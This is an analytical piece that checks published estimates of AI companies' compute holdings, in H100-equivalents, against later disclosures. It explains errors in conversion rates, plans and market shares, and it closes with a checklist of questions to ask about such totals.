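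The LessWrong post's figure for Microsoft was too low partly because of the conversion rate it used. Valuing each Blackwell at 2.53 H100e instead of 2.2 would have added 280,000 H100e, about a third of the shortfall. The larger problem was the estimate of Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales. The author noted that the projected purchases would make up 12% of Nvidia's revenue, whereas Epoch AI later estimated Microsoft's share of data center revenue at 21%. The figure for Microsoft was too low even though the author overestimated Nvidia's total 2025 sales, expecting about 13 million H100e when the later estimate was roughly 8 to 10 million.

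Epoch AI compared chips at 16-bit precision in October 2024 but uses 8-bit precision in its later figures, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Nvidia's main chips have the same H100e value either way, but a TPU v4 counts as 0.28 H100e at 16-bit and 0.14 at 8-bit. TPUs made up about 1 million of Google's 1.24 million H100e. If half of that TPU compute came from v4s, switching to 8-bit would lower Google's total by 250,000 H100e, more than half of the gap in the table's first row.

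### Meta's target of 600,000

In January 2024 Meta said it planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. The LessWrong post treated that target as a count and derived Microsoft's figure from it. Epoch AI found no confirmation from Meta that it had reached the target.

Analysts also disagree about what Meta announced. Epoch AI says Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips during 2024. The LessWrong author understood the announcement to mean that Meta would have 350,000 H100s in total, including those it already had.

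Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers in 2024 by Omdia's count, which is a third short of its target on Epoch AI's reading. On the other reading, Meta met the target, because it reportedly had 150,000 H100s at the start of the year and would have ended with about 374,000. Omdia's count may also cover only part of the year, since its totals for Nvidia are well below Epoch AI's. Applying Epoch AI's 11% share for Meta to the 2.7 million Hoppers sold that year gives about 300,000.

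Meta may well have owned 600,000 H100e by December. Its recent Nvidia chips came to about 500,000, and A100s and AMD chips could have supplied the rest, since Omdia estimates that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip that year. It is less likely that all of them were running. The target was therefore a reasonable best guess for what Meta owned, but it should not have served as a lower bound.

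The multiplier contributed more to the error in the Microsoft estimate than the target did. Epoch AI's later shares imply that Microsoft bought 1.9 times as many Nvidia chips as Meta, while the estimate assumed 1.25 to 1.5 times.

A company's target can also show that an outside estimate is too high. Dean's figure for Meta at the end of 2024 was 1.1 million H100e, over 80% above Meta's own target.

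Other plans were much less accurate. Dean assumed xAI would spend the roughly $30 billion it had announced for servers in 2025, and converted that to 1.3 million additional H100e. xAI had only 554,000 in total at the end of the year, or about 830,000 if it had already received the chips for the second Colossus 2 cluster.

### Tests against companies' own figures

Only the table's rows for OpenAI and xAI are based mainly on what the companies later disclosed. Anthropic's prospectus broadly supports the spending figure for that company, but the rental price is still an assumption.

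OpenAI reported 0.6 GW for the end of 2024. Dean's estimate of 460,000 H100e implies about 0.67 GW if they were all H100s using 1,453 W each, so the estimate was around 10% too high. Dean assumed only 1,000 W per H100e that year, which gives 0.46 GW, so someone comparing only the power figures would have concluded that the estimate was too low.

Dean expected the leading lab to use an average of 1 million H100e over 2025. OpenAI's average was about 0.9 million if it grew at a steady rate. The forecast looks far too low only when compared with OpenAI's year-end figure of 1.74 million. Dean also forecast that the lab's compute bill would be $16 billion, close to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent.

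For xAI, the low end of the LessWrong post's range is 540,000 H100e, 3% below the figure based on SpaceX's filing, but the agreement is mostly luck. The post assumes 100,000 H100s and at least 200,000 Blackwells, the latter already reduced from Musk's claim of 300,000 by the summer. xAI actually had about 200,000 Hoppers and 140,000 Blackwells, so the undercount of Hoppers offset the overcount of Blackwells.

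Disclosures can also test individual steps of a method. The average Hopper price of $25,000 from Huang's figures is well inside the range that Epoch AI used in 2024. CoreWeave disclosed growing from 53,000 GPUs and 70 MW at the end of 2023 to 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. The added chips, nearly all H100s or H200s, therefore drew 1,472 W each, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1,454 W from server specifications. This strongly supports the conversion from power to chips, at least for that generation.

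Most of the other comparisons are between estimates by people who share data and comment on each other's work. Dean and Epoch AI both used Omdia's figures for 2024, so their agreement on Microsoft's 3.5 million is weaker evidence than it seems. If Omdia overstated Microsoft's purchases, the forecast and the figure used to score it could both be too high. Dean also checked the starting figures against Epoch AI's earlier ranges, and Epoch AI later thanked Dean for feedback on its estimates. The LessWrong author thanked Josh You, a co-author of several Epoch AI estimates, and warned that the post and Epoch AI's 2024 figures were probably not independent.

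### Questions to ask about someone else's total

1. Does it count chips that are sold or running, and owned or used? If the author doesn't specify, the method usually shows which.
2. Is it a year-end figure or an average over the year?
3. What is each chip type worth in H100e, and at what precision?
4. Which inputs are plans? Remove them and see how much of the total is left.
5. What price per H100e does it assume, and is that price plausible for companies that design their own chips?
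6. Are the starting figure and the growth rate each plausible on their own? Two errors may cancel in the first year and not in the second.
7. What share of the chip maker's sales does each company's figure imply? An implausible share means that the company's figure or the maker's total is wrong.
8. Who first produced the number? Network World reports that American hyperscalers own more than 60% of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which announced the data, puts the share at over 70%.
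9. Do the estimates cited in support use the same inputs? If so, they should count as one.
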